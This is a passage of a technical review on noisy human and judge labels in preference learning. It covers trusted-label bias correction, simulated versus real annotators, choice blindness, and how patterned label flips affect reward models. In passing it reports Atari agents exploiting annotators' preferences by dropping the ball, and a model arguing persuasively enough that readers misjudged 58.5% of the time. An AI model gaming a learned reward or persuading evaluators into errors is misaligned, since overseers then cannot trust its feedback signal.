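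The researchers then trained simulated robots. In a task of sweeping an object into a hole, one of four simulated experts always gave reversed preferences. The robot trained with TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward and nearly zero for a standard method that treats all experts as equally reliable. The next best method, which filters suspicious labels, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, replacing an expert who guessed with one who gave reversed preferences raised the return from 263 to 533, because the reversed labels carried usable information. On this task, a Dawid-Skene model of the experts levelled off at a return of about 850, compared with about 950 for TriTrust.

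The method can make good use of experts who consistently reverse their preferences, but such experts are probably rare among real annotators. When the simulated opponent reversed its preferences only a quarter or half of the time, its weight stayed near zero or became slightly positive, so the method gained little from it. A single weight also cannot describe someone who is reliable about medicine but unreliable about law.

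Reversing labels can do harm when people want different things, as Hosseini and colleagues warn. In the example of the students and college funding, the reward fitted to everyone's votes is 2.6 for scholarships, 1.9 for the Pell Grant and 0 for loans. The poorer 20% prefer the grant to scholarships, loans to scholarships, and the grant to loans. Starting from zero trust, each vote pulls their weight up or down by half the fitted gap, depending on whether it agrees with the fitted reward:

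(−0.7 − 2.6 + 1.9) / 2 = −0.7.

Their trust weight turns negative, and training then reads their votes for the Pell Grant as votes against it.

A few labels that developers know to be right can show which of two opposite rewards is better, without relying on the majority of sources. Suppose one reward agrees with trusted labels 70% of the time and the other 30%. Choosing the reward that agrees with more of 21 trusted labels would identify the better one 97% of the time.

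### Correcting many labels with a few trusted ones

Developers can also use trusted labels to measure the error of a cheap source. Suppose they want to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. A judge model picks the longer one in 60% of 10,000 pairs. Developers also have trusted human labels for a random 100 of these pairs. On those 100, the judge picks the longer answer 62 times and people pick it 50 times. The judge overstates the preference by 12 points, so the corrected estimate is 48%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, works even if every judge label has the same bias.

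The size of the small sample limits the correction's precision. If the judge and the people disagree on 20 of the 100 pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about four points, compared with five for an estimate that uses the human labels alone, and a million more judge labels would not reduce it. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *ABC-Align* that, except in a special case, the error variance of methods that remove the whole bias on average shrinks only with the number of trusted labels. They also cite a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

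ABC-Align accepts a little bias in return for less noise. During training, it compares the parameter update from trusted labels with the update from the judge's labels on the same pairs, and applies only a fraction a of the difference. In the simple case of estimating one number, the best fraction is

a = B² / (B² + v),

where B is the judge's bias and v is the variance of the full correction. With a bias of 12 points and a standard error of 4, a is 0.9. With a bias of 2 points it is 0.2, and the typical error falls from 4 points to 1.8. The method adjusts the fraction as training proceeds, along with a second setting that affects only the noise.

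Frankel and colleagues trained the final layer of a Llama-3.2-3B reward model on about 80,000 preference pairs. They treated 1% of the original labels as trusted and flipped 20% of the rest. ABC-Align reached a pairwise accuracy of 77%, compared with 70% for a full correction and 64% for the trusted labels alone.

They also replaced the random flips with real models' judgments, whose errors clustered around verbosity and formatting. This table gives pairwise accuracy (%) with 5% trusted labels.

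| Judge | Agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82 | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-2 Large | 66 | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| Untrained scorer | 50 | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

Pooling becomes harmful as the judge gets worse, which fits the theory. But bias correction can't easily explain the last row, where ABC-Align gains five points from the labels of an untrained scorer that agrees with people no more often than chance. Some of the method's advantage must therefore come from a change in training that doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy. The best result also came from the second-best judge.

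### What the trusted sample must satisfy

The correction assumes that the trusted pairs are a random sample from the same kinds of prompts and outputs as the rest. If the judge favours long answers in conversation but not in mathematics, a trusted sample of mathematics problems will show no bias, and the method will leave the conversational labels uncorrected. The judge must also label the trusted pairs, because the method estimates the bias by comparing the judge's labels with the trusted ones.

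The trusted labels have to record the preference that developers want the model to learn. If the people who supply them favor longer responses as much as the judge does, the two will agree and the bias will seem to be zero. More careful annotators, more time or better tools might remove the shared error, but another group working under the same conditions would not. Frankel and colleagues tested DPO with UltraFeedback's original labels as the human standard, although those labels are machine-generated. Their experiment shows that the method can recover a chosen standard, but it doesn't test whether that standard is biased.

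The size of the trusted sample matters most when the bias is small or confined to a few topics. In the longer-answers example, measuring the bias to within a standard error of one point would take about 1,600 trusted labels instead of 100. If 1% of the prompts are about drug doses, a random sample of 100 would contain about one such question, far too few to reveal a bias specific to that topic. Developers could deliberately sample more of these questions, but they would have to suspect the topic in advance and reweight the sample to match the full data.

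Training also changes the model's outputs, so a judge's errors on a sample of the starting model's answers may be a poor guide to its errors on the trained policy's answers. Frankel and colleagues therefore used both the judge and the trusted source to score new outputs at every step of their reinforcement learning experiment. The task was school mathematics, where a program can check each answer. For qualities such as tact, people would have to keep labelling new outputs throughout training.

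## How real annotators err compared with simulated ones

Having people label new outputs throughout training is slow and expensive, so researchers often test their methods on simulated annotators. A simulated annotator is a program that labels outputs instantly using a known gold reward, and researchers can measure exactly how much its errors reduce performance. The results apply to human annotators only if they err in similar ways.

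### The flaws in B-Pref's annotators

The standard simulated annotators come from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a robotics benchmark in which an annotator compares two short clips of a simulated robot walking or handling objects. The ideal annotator always picks the clip with the higher total gold reward, R. Five variants each add one flaw.

| Flaw | What the program does |
|---|---|
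| Random in close choices | Picks clip A with probability σ(R(A) − R(B)) |
| Short-sighted | Multiplies the reward of a step n steps before the end by 0.9ⁿ, then picks the higher total |
| Skips | Gives no label if both totals fall below a threshold |
| Declares ties | Calls the clips equal if their totals differ by less than a threshold |
| Makes mistakes | Picks the better clip, then reverses the label 10% of the time |

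Lee and colleagues tested these simulated annotators with two learning algorithms on four tasks. Both algorithms often did badly when the annotator gave wrong labels, whether by mistake or because it chose somewhat randomly between close options. Skipped comparisons and ties did much less harm, and for a four-legged robot they even led to better results than perfect labels. The effect on learning therefore depends on which of these flaws real annotators have. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single variant that matches a real person, though developers can combine them.

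### How people handle hard comparisons

People seem less reliable when a choice is close. When the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons after three days, they picked the same side in 74% of the cases they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those marked "slightly better". B-Pref's random annotator is also less consistent on close choices, but the 15-point difference among people comes from only 75 comparisons and has a standard error of about 11 points. A switch from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as a change, which makes close choices look less stable than if only reversals counted. The 74% is harder to reconcile with the simulation, which makes the choice almost certain when the gap is wide.

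An older study of video games also found that people miss small differences. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on comparisons of 1.7-second clips. Contractors labelled some of the clips, and a program labelled the rest using the game's score. In Q*bert, where players score by covering tiles, the reward model trained on the program's labels could distinguish covering one tile from covering two, but the one trained on human labels could not.

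Another weakness of the random annotator's formula is that it depends on the units of the reward. If a task's designer multiplied every reward by ten, the simulated annotator would become almost perfect, but a person watching the same clips would make the same choices as before.

Ties are common among real annotators. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 judgments (18%) were ties. B-Pref's simulated annotators use one sharp threshold for declaring a tie, whereas people seem to differ in how large a difference they need to see before picking a side. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a clear choice. When two people both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

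There is less evidence about when annotators skip a comparison. Ibarz and colleagues let annotators mark two clips as incomparable and, as is usual, discarded those pairs. B-Pref assumes that annotators skip a pair when both clips are bad, but they might just as easily skip two clips that are good in different ways.

Ibarz and colleagues report that their contractors made outright mistakes 5 to 10% of the time, so B-Pref's simulated rate of 10% is at the top of that range. They don't explain how they identified these mistakes. In tests with simulated mistakes, such rates did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. The reward model Ibarz and colleagues used assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to flipping 5% of answers. The least realistic part of B-Pref's rule is probably that the error rate stays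 the same no matter how tired the annotator is or how hard the pair is to compare.

### What people value in a clip

B-Pref's simulated short-sighted annotator gives the last ten steps of a long clip about 65% of the total weight. People probably don't weight every moment equally, but they may not weight moments by recency. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a reward model that learns from human labels how much each moment counts. The model tended to give weight to critical events, and it solved control tasks on which earlier methods failed.

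*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) more directly compared two models of what people value. Participants learned a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Each move on an ordinary road costs 1 dollar, coins add 1, hitting a sheep costs 50 and reaching the destination earns 50. The participants then compared pairs of short routes. Removing people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

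The usual model assumes that people compare the sums of the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible play. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

where V is the most that the van could still earn from a position. The chance of preferring clip A to clip B is then σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

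If the van is five moves from its destination on ordinary roads, the first four moves each give a reward of -1 and the last gives 50, so V(start) is 46.

1. In clip A, the van moves two cells towards the destination. The rewards sum to −2 and V(end) is 48, so the regret is 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0.
2. In clip B, it moves two cells away. The rewards again sum to −2, but V(end) is 44, so the regret is 46 − (−2 + 44) = 4.

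The model based on summed rewards predicts an even split between the clips, while the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer clip A.

Regret predicted the participants' choices better, with an average loss of 0.57 on held-out data, compared with 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the participants' actual answers a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. Even regret left most of the variation unexplained, though part of this was unavoidable because the loss on an answer of "same" can never be lower than 0.69.

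The result is evidence that people don't judge clips only by the rewards they see, since participants also cared about where the van was when a clip ended. It is weaker evidence against short-sightedness, because Knox and colleagues combined the values of the start and end positions into one measure. If a participant forgot the start and considered only where the van ended up, their choices could still fit the regret model.

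Assuming the wrong preference model led to worse policies. With few labels, a learner that assumed regret reached near-optimal play more often than one that assumed summed rewards. With many labels both reached it, but the summed-reward learner did so only because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help it. Without that batch, its policy was worse than random driving.

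Comparing summed rewards for clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step. If each move earned 1 dollar instead of costing 1 dollar, all the sums would rise by the same amount and every predicted choice would stay the same, but the best policy would be to drive around forever without reaching the destination.

The distinction between the two preference models matters less for chatbots, because developers usually treat a whole answer as a single step. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the models largely coincide in that case. The distinction would matter again for comparisons of long conversations or of agents working through many steps.

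### Measured rates and their yardsticks

Published figures for human error range from 5% to 60%, largely because they measure different things.

| Labels | Reported rate | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Atari clips | 5–10% mistakes | Not stated |
| Chatbot answers on MT-Bench | 19–37% disagreement | Experts |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 63% agreement | Anthropic's researchers |
| The same dialogues, judged again in 2026 | 56% agreement | The original labels |
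| Answers used to train InstructGPT | About 73% agreement | Other labellers |
| Research reports | 71% agreement | Other experts |
| Robot-hand clips, two datasets | 60% and 55% contradiction | The task's reward |

MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions for testing chatbots. Its figures are the range of error rates that Gao and colleagues collected. InstructGPT was OpenAI's 2022 model for following instructions. How researchers treat ties can alone change such figures a lot. If they count it as disagreement when one annotator calls a tie and another picks a winner, agreement will be much lower than if they drop ties first.

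An agreement rate is also not an error rate. Suppose each pair has one right answer and two annotators err independently with the same probability e. The earlier formula for how often two annotators agree then gives

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2,

where a is the agreement rate. An agreement rate of 73% again implies an error rate of about 16%, and 63% implies about 25%. The error rate is lower than the disagreement rate because either annotator's mistake can cause a disagreement.

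The calculation depends entirely on its assumptions. Each row of this table describes annotators who agree 73% of the time.

| What the annotators do | Share of labels against the true preference |
|---|---|
| Each errs at random on 16% of pairs | 16% |
| No one makes a mistake, but every pair has a reward gap of 1.65, so votes split | 16%, all of them ordinary Bradley-Terry votes |
| They pick at random on the 54% of pairs that are exact ties, and always pick the better output on the rest | 0% |
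| They share a view that is wrong on 20% of pairs, and each departs from it at random 16% of the time | 30% |

The last row shows why shared bias is invisible to this calculation. If everyone preferred the longer answer every time, agreement would be 100%.

A third annotator would not help distinguish these cases. With three votes per pair, the agreement rate determines the share of unanimous pairs, which is about 60% in every row. A fourth annotator would help a little, because all four would agree on 50% of pairs if errors were spread evenly and on 53% if errors occurred only on exact ties. Telling those two cases apart would take more than a thousand pairs, and the votes would still not reveal the shared bias.

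The calculation helps check other people's interpretations of agreement rates. Wu infers from the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers on Anthropic's dialogues that 10 to 15% of the labels are noise. If errors are independent and each comparison has one right answer, a crowdworker error rate of 15% would require the researchers to be wrong 31% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%. Wu's estimate is more plausible if it excludes honest disagreement over close pairs, but the agreement rate alone can't show how common such disagreement is.

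A model can match an individual expert's preferences more often than two experts match each other. If a share q of experts favours one report in a pair, where q is at least one half, two random experts agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². A model that always predicts the majority's choice matches a random expert with probability q, which is never lower. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the 71% agreement between its experts as a practical upper bound on a model's accuracy. At that level of agreement, a model that always predicts the majority's choice would match individual labels between 71% and 83% of the time, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. The paper's model reached 66%, so it may have had much more room to improve than the comparison with 71% suggests.

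### Error or a different criterion

The highest figures in the table come from a task in which a simulated robot hand has to turn a pen. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that the human labels, which they call exceptionally noisy, contradicted the task's reward on 60% of pairs in one dataset and 55% in another.

Carelessness alone can't produce an error rate above 50%, since someone who guessed on every pair would be right half the time. But each dataset has only 100 pairs, according to *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), so the rates have a standard error of about five points. The 55% rate is consistent with labels unrelated to the reward, and the 60% rate is only two standard errors above chance. The paper describes the annotators as domain experts following specific criteria, so they may have been judging something other than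 the reward.

Agents trained on the pen labels still did fairly well. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 on one dataset and 89 on the other, while a competing method scored 76 and 75. In their tests on a four-legged robot, every method got worse as the share of randomly flipped labels approached 50%. This difference suggests the pen labels contain useful information about a different criterion.

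Another explanation is that agents trained on a fixed set of recordings can do well even with a poor reward, because training keeps them close to the recorded behaviour. Yang and colleagues chose their main tasks partly to avoid this effect, and for the pen task they added a term that rewards imitation. Researchers could measure how much the labels contributed by training the same agents on shuffled labels, and could check whether the original judgments were consistent by asking a second group of experts to apply the same criteria.

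Other experiments give clearer evidence that people use a criterion other than the reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a robot while the interface displayed each clip's total reward. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total because the movement in the other clip looked clumsy or indirect. They could see which clip had the higher total, so misjudging the reward can't explain their choice.

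In Atari games, annotators' preferences differed from the game's score. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so an agent could gain by dropping the ball to set up an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and Ibarz and colleagues found that this trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

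Whether to call such labels errors depends on what developers want. If they want a robot that moves smoothly, the volunteers' labels are right and the task's reward is incomplete. The Atari labels are harder to defend, because the annotators were trying to help the agent play well. Each label may have been a reasonable judgment of its clip, but together they taught the agent the wrong behavior. Counting how often labels contradict the gold reward can't distinguish either case from careless labeling.

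### Swapped choices

Annotators may also have a weak grasp of what they chose. Wu asked 50 people to each compare 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dialogues. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants the chosen answer alone on a new page and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead and described it as the participant's choice. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

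This is an instance of choice blindness, and earlier experiments with photographs of faces found a similar rate. But the participants' justifications suggest that some of them remembered their choice better than the 91% implies. In 69 cases (35%), the justification described the answer the person had originally picked. Another 71 were too vague to trace to either answer. Only 42 (21%) clearly drew on the swapped answer. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some participants may therefore have noticed the swap but not bothered to complain, or assumed that the website was at fault.

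The 91% measures how often participants failed to report a swap, so it is not a flip rate for ordinary labelling. The swap came after participants had made their choices, so it reversed no preference, and annotation projects don't normally swap answers. A participant could choose carefully and still miss the swap after forgetting the wording of two unfamiliar texts.

The experiment undermines the common quality check of asking annotators for reasons. When participants did not report a swap, the justifications they wrote were as long as their genuine ones and took about as much time to write.

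### What the simulations leave out

The most important omission from B-Pref's simulated annotators is a shared preference that departs from the gold reward, such as a preference for graceful movement, long answers or agreement with the user. In four of the five variants, an annotator who states a preference is more likely to pick the better clip, so a majority of many such annotators would be right on every pair. Only the short-sighted annotator can consistently favour the worse clip, and it does so in just one way.

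B-Pref's simulated annotators also all have the same reward. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) instead simulates users who each weigh three features of a robot's behaviour differently. Because it still uses B-Pref's scheme for mistakes, the users' errors have no shared bias. The scheme altered 16% of the labels in one condition and 28% in another.

Simulated annotators also omit the effect of the interface. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the delivery game to test whether the way people are asked for preferences changes their choices. All participants learned the same rewards. When the screen also displayed each clip's regret, their choices moved closer to the regret model, and when it displayed summed rewards, their choices moved closer to the summed-reward model, although no one had told them to use the numbers. Teaching people to follow one of the models had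 a similar effect, as did rewording the question in some settings.

The effect of teaching did not always carry over to a new game. Participants taught to sum rewards still did so, but those taught regret no longer followed it. The regret group also reported more trouble focusing, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. They cite other research in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. A simulated annotator's error rate does not change with the wording of the question or the purpose of the labels.

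These omissions do not always change training results. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two kinds of labels on seven robotics datasets. Agents averaged 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human ones, and most of the difference came from one walking dataset, where the score fell from 108 to 91. In Atari, human labels did about as well as simulated ones in most of the nine games and better in one, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the three worse results mainly to the annotators' different aims and, in Montezuma's Revenge, also to ordinary mistakes.

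## Whether the pattern of errors matters at the same error rate

Gao and colleagues concluded in 2024 that damage depends only on how many labels are wrong, because three kinds of simulated error did similar harm at equal rates. If so, it would hardly matter that simulated annotators err on different pairs from real ones. Two studies from 2026, one with simulated robots and one with reward models for dialogue, suggest that the kind of error also matters. They conflict with the 2024 result less than it seems, because they included kinds of error that it left out.

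### Errors that depend on what the robot did

Li and colleagues tested RIME, a method designed to filter out randomly flipped labels. RIME compares each label with the reward model's current prediction. It keeps labels that roughly agree with the prediction and reverses labels that strongly contradict it.

A program labelled pairs of clips by always choosing the one with the higher true reward. The clips came from three simulated walking or running robots and three tasks for a robot arm. The researchers then reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels, either at random or according to a pattern, and ran training five times for each combination. The table gives average returns (total true reward, so higher is better) with 30% of the labels wrong.

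| Where the errors fall | HalfCheetah | Walker | Quadruped | Arm pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 473 | 363 | 313 | 2,782 |
| Clips with similar movements | 381 | 517 | 214 | 1,306 |
| Clips that differ greatly in joint force (for the arm, in movement) | 440 | 625 | 216 | 3,477 |
| Clips to which the reward model gives close scores | 182 | 498 | 195 | 865 |
| A mix of similar movements and close scores | 295 | 369 | 156 | 1,124 |

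Errors on closely scored clips did the clearest damage. On HalfCheetah, they lowered the return by 291 points more than random flips did, a difference of about 4.6 standard errors. At a 40% error rate, the return fell to 2, compared with 309 under random flips. But Walker did no worse with these errors than with random ones. Errors tied to force or movement often did less harm than random flips. With 40% of labels wrong, the arm scored 2,907 under that pattern and 1,238 under random flips, perhaps because RIME can learn to recognise such a regular mistake.

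In the published returns for all six tasks, patterned errors did worse than random ones in 114 of 156 comparisons. This count overstates the evidence because all the patterns for a given task and error rate are compared with the same five runs with random flips. If those runs happen to do well, every pattern looks harmful. That may be why patterned errors did worse in 35 of 39 comparisons at a 10% error rate but only 21 of 39 at 20%. For one of the mixed patterns, the researchers also tried several mixtures for each task and error rate and reported the "optimum", which probably favours harmful mixtures.

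RIME can be expected to miss errors on close pairs because the two possible labels have similar losses. If the reward model gives clip A a 52% chance of being preferred, the log loss is 0.65 for a label favouring A and 0.73 for the opposite label. At 95%, the losses are 0.05 and 3.0, so a wrong label stands out.

No filter can fully escape this problem. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true reward gap would often misjudge whether a single label had been reversed. If reversed and correct labels were equally common, the lowest possible error rate would be

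1 / (1 + e^gap),

which is 45% at a gap of 0.2 and 3% at a gap of 3.5.

### Learning without a filter

Li and colleagues also tested PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, three methods with no step for finding wrong labels. They report that in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, RIME was not consistently the best of the four. The shares are lower, at 81%, 50% and 28%, when calculated from the final returns in their tables.

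If all four methods were equally good, RIME would miss first place 75% of the time by chance, so these shares count against it only on HalfCheetah. Under patterned errors, RIME had a lower return than PEBBLE in 18 of 28 cases on HalfCheetah, 8 of 28 on Walker and 4 of 28 on Quadruped.

PEBBLE's results also suggest that much of the harm comes from how patterned errors interact with the filter. Over the six tasks, patterned errors gave PEBBLE a lower return than random flips in only 70 of 168 comparisons. With 40% of labels wrong on closely scored HalfCheetah clips, PEBBLE scored 188 and RIME scored 2. Errors that combined large differences in force with close scores did reliably hurt PEBBLE, lowering its return in 11 of 12 comparisons on the walking and running robots. But the study mostly shows that a filter for random flips can fail on other errors, not that patterned errors are worse for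 learning in general.

Knowing the pattern of errors helps a great deal. When the researchers knew that errors fell on pairs of similar clips, and what share of the labels were wrong, discarding that share of pairs, starting with the most similar, consistently improved RIME on Walker. Real projects seldom have this information.

### A judge that was wrong 46% of the time

Some patterns make errors less harmful. Li and colleagues replaced the labelling program with Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that can interpret images, and asked the models which of two images was closer to the goal. The tasks were balancing a pole upright on a cart (CartPole) and pushing a ball into a goal with a robot arm. They compared each model's labels with labels randomly flipped to give the same error rate.

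| Task and judge size (parameters) | Wrong labels | Return with the judge | Return with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest judge mislabeled nearly half the CartPole pairs, yet an agent trained on its labels still learned the task. Training with labels flipped at random at the same rate failed completely. Li and colleagues explain that most of the judge's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, where the choice hardly matters.

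A simple example shows how this could work. Suppose 90% of pairs look almost the same and the judge guesses on them, but it errs on only 8% of the rest. Its overall error rate is

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 8% = 45.8%.

On the clear pairs, the judge's labels favour the better image by 92 to 8. With random flips, the labels on every pair favour it by only 54 to 46. By the earlier (1 − 2ε)² rule, the judge's labels on the clear pairs alone carry ten times as much information as the whole randomly flipped dataset.

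The other rows don't support a general rule. Random flips gave higher returns in four of the six comparisons, including the 7% case on CartPole, and the agent didn't learn the soccer task from any judge's labels. The larger judges had only one run each. The researchers also dropped any pair for which a judge declined to choose. They illustrate the explanation with examples but don't measure how the errors were distributed, so the CartPole result shows that the effect is possible but doesn't establish how often it occurs.

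### Reward models trained on reversed labels

Wu's experiment with Anthropic's dialogues tests the same question on language data. On a curve fitted to the results, the average reward gap halved at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and 33% for Gemma-2-2B (2 billion).

Random flips shrink gaps, so some halving is expected. Under the Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data, a flip rate of 15% halves a gap of 3, 23% halves a gap of 1, and nearly 25% halves a very small one. DeBERTa's figure fits that range. Gemma's is above it, which may reflect how the larger model fits individual labels, or the curve itself, since Wu tested no rates between 30% and 50%.

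With 30% of the labels reversed, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, but it ordered 20% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. It also relied more on length, with the correlation between an answer's length and its score rising from 0.16 to 0.29. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, the rank correlation was 0.39. Random errors can therefore give a model a systematic bias, because it comes to rely on a feature that is easy to detect.

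Wu then kept the share of reversed labels at 30% but changed which pairs were reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left much of it intact.

A simple calculation predicts the opposite. Suppose outputs differ in one trait, and the true gap is 0.2 on 30% of pairs, 1 on 40% and 3 on 30%. At the start of training, each label pulls on the trait's weight in proportion to the gap, so the pairs with the widest gap supply 81% of the pull and those with the narrowest supply less than 1%. The table compares the pull that remains after each kind of reversal with Wu's results for DeBERTa.

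| Labels reversed | Predicted pull, relative to clean labels | Test pairs that DeBERTa reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Closest 30% | 99% | 40% |
| Clearest 30% | −62% | 23% |

In the calculation, reversing the clearest pairs teaches the model the wrong preference, while reversing the closest pairs has almost no effect. A real network learns many traits at once, so it may not match these numbers, but the disagreement is large.

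Part of Wu's result could come from how closeness was measured. The paper doesn't specify whose scores determined the gaps. If a weak reward model produced them, it may have given similar scores to answers that differ in some way it had not learned, and labels on such pairs would be unusually informative. That could explain why reversing the closest pairs did damage, but not why reversing the clearest ones did so little, so the result should be replicated with gaps from a known gold reward.

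### Choosing among 64 answers

In Wu's best-of-N test, choosing among 64 answers raised the gold score by 0.335 with the original labels and by about zero with 50% of the labels reversed.

The corrupted models gave their chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew, but this would happen with any scoring rule. If a program gave each answer a random number from a standard normal distribution, the average highest score would rise from 0 with one answer to about 2.3 with 64. Rising scores are therefore no evidence that a reward model works, and developers who watched only those scores would have missed the problem.

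Wu reports the test only for random reversals, so it concerns the number of errors more than their pattern. The language model also was not trained further in the test, and such training could exploit a reward model's mistakes more thoroughly than choosing among 64 answers can.

### Why the 2024 study found so little difference

In all three kinds of error in Gao and colleagues' experiments, no pair is mislabeled more than half the time, and the probability of an error is either constant or depends only on the reward gap between the two outputs.

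The Bradley-Terry errors suit the learner especially well because the simulated annotator's formula, σ(gap/γ), is exactly the Bradley-Terry model for a reward divided by γ. At a 40% error rate on summaries, γ was 3.9, so a gap of 3 would look like a gap of 0.77. This rescaling keeps the outputs in the same order, and as Sun and colleagues argue, picking the best output requires only that order. Random flips also shrink the gaps, and Gaussian errors produce a very similar curve. Since all three kinds of error weaken the same signal, it is not surprising that they did similar harm.

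Theory supports treating errors below one half as a separate case. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied labels that sort items into two classes. They proved that if every item's flip rate is below one half, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones, whatever the flip rate depends on. The price is precision. If ρ is the highest flip rate for any item, the classifier's excess error on clean labels can be up to

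1 / (1 − 2ρ)

times its excess error on noisy ones. That is 5 times at a flip rate of 40% and 50 times at 49%.

This result assumes a model flexible enough to treat each item separately. A reward model is less flexible because it must give each output a single score. In Xing's example with three outputs, uneven flip rates below one half produced the wrong ranking. That cannot happen if the flip rate depends only on the gap and never rises as the gap widens. The better of two outputs then wins more often against every other output, so it has more wins in total, and total wins determine the fitted ranking when all comparisons are equally common. Menon and colleagues prove a similar result for ranking items in ordinary classification.

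The 2026 tests break these conditions. Wu reversed every label in the group of closest pairs, and Li and colleagues did the same to the pairs that the reward model scored most closely. The flip rate among those pairs is 100%, so their labels consistently favor the wrong output. An annotator who can't tell two outputs apart would guess and be wrong about half the time. Guessing on the closest 30% of pairs would make about 15% of all labels wrong, so confusion alone could not produce Wu's reversed labels.

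The robot study treated two clips as close when the reward model gave them similar scores. Early in training, the model gives similar scores even to clips that differ greatly, because it has not yet learned what matters. Reversing the labels on those pairs gives the model false information where it has the most to learn. An annotator who struggles to tell similar clips apart would mislabel other pairs.

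The evidence on real annotators fits guessing better than reversal. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes more disagreement in real preference data on complex or ambiguous prompts. Guessing produces disagreement, whereas annotators who all reversed the same pairs would agree with one another. Still, people can be wrong more than half the time when something misleads them. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time after a model had learned to argue persuasively.

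One recent test offers weak evidence that errors on close comparisons are harmless. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, trained models on labels that identify which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. Flipping labels at random lowered the models' win rates. Errors concentrated on close comparisons did not, and for one version the win rate rose from 56% to 59% as these errors became more common. Chittepu and colleagues don't report how many labels these errors reversed, so the two kinds of error can't be compared at the same rate. At the highest error setting, two preferences whose strengths differed by 2 points would keep the correct label only 53% of the time. If nearly random labels did no harm, the labels may not have contributed much to the win rate in that test.

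### Which claim survives

The 2024 finding still holds for errors whose probability depends only on the true gap, does not rise as the gap widens, and stays below one half. For such errors, the error rate is a reasonable guide to how much harm they do, although the CartPole judge shows that even guessing can be much less harmful than random flips when the judge guesses on pairs that hardly matter.

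The finding doesn't extend to errors that depend on some other feature of the outputs. Luo and colleagues compared the two cases in simulations with 10% to 40% of labels reversed. They measured how far the learned reward was from the true one, both overall and in direction. If the direction is wrong, the model gives features the wrong weights relative to each other.

| Errors and method | Relative error in the reward | Error in direction (radians) |
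|---|---|---|
| Random flips, plain DPO | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Random flips, rDPO | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Flips tied to an irrelevant feature, plain DPO | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Flips tied to an irrelevant feature, rDPO | 0.56 | 0.59 |

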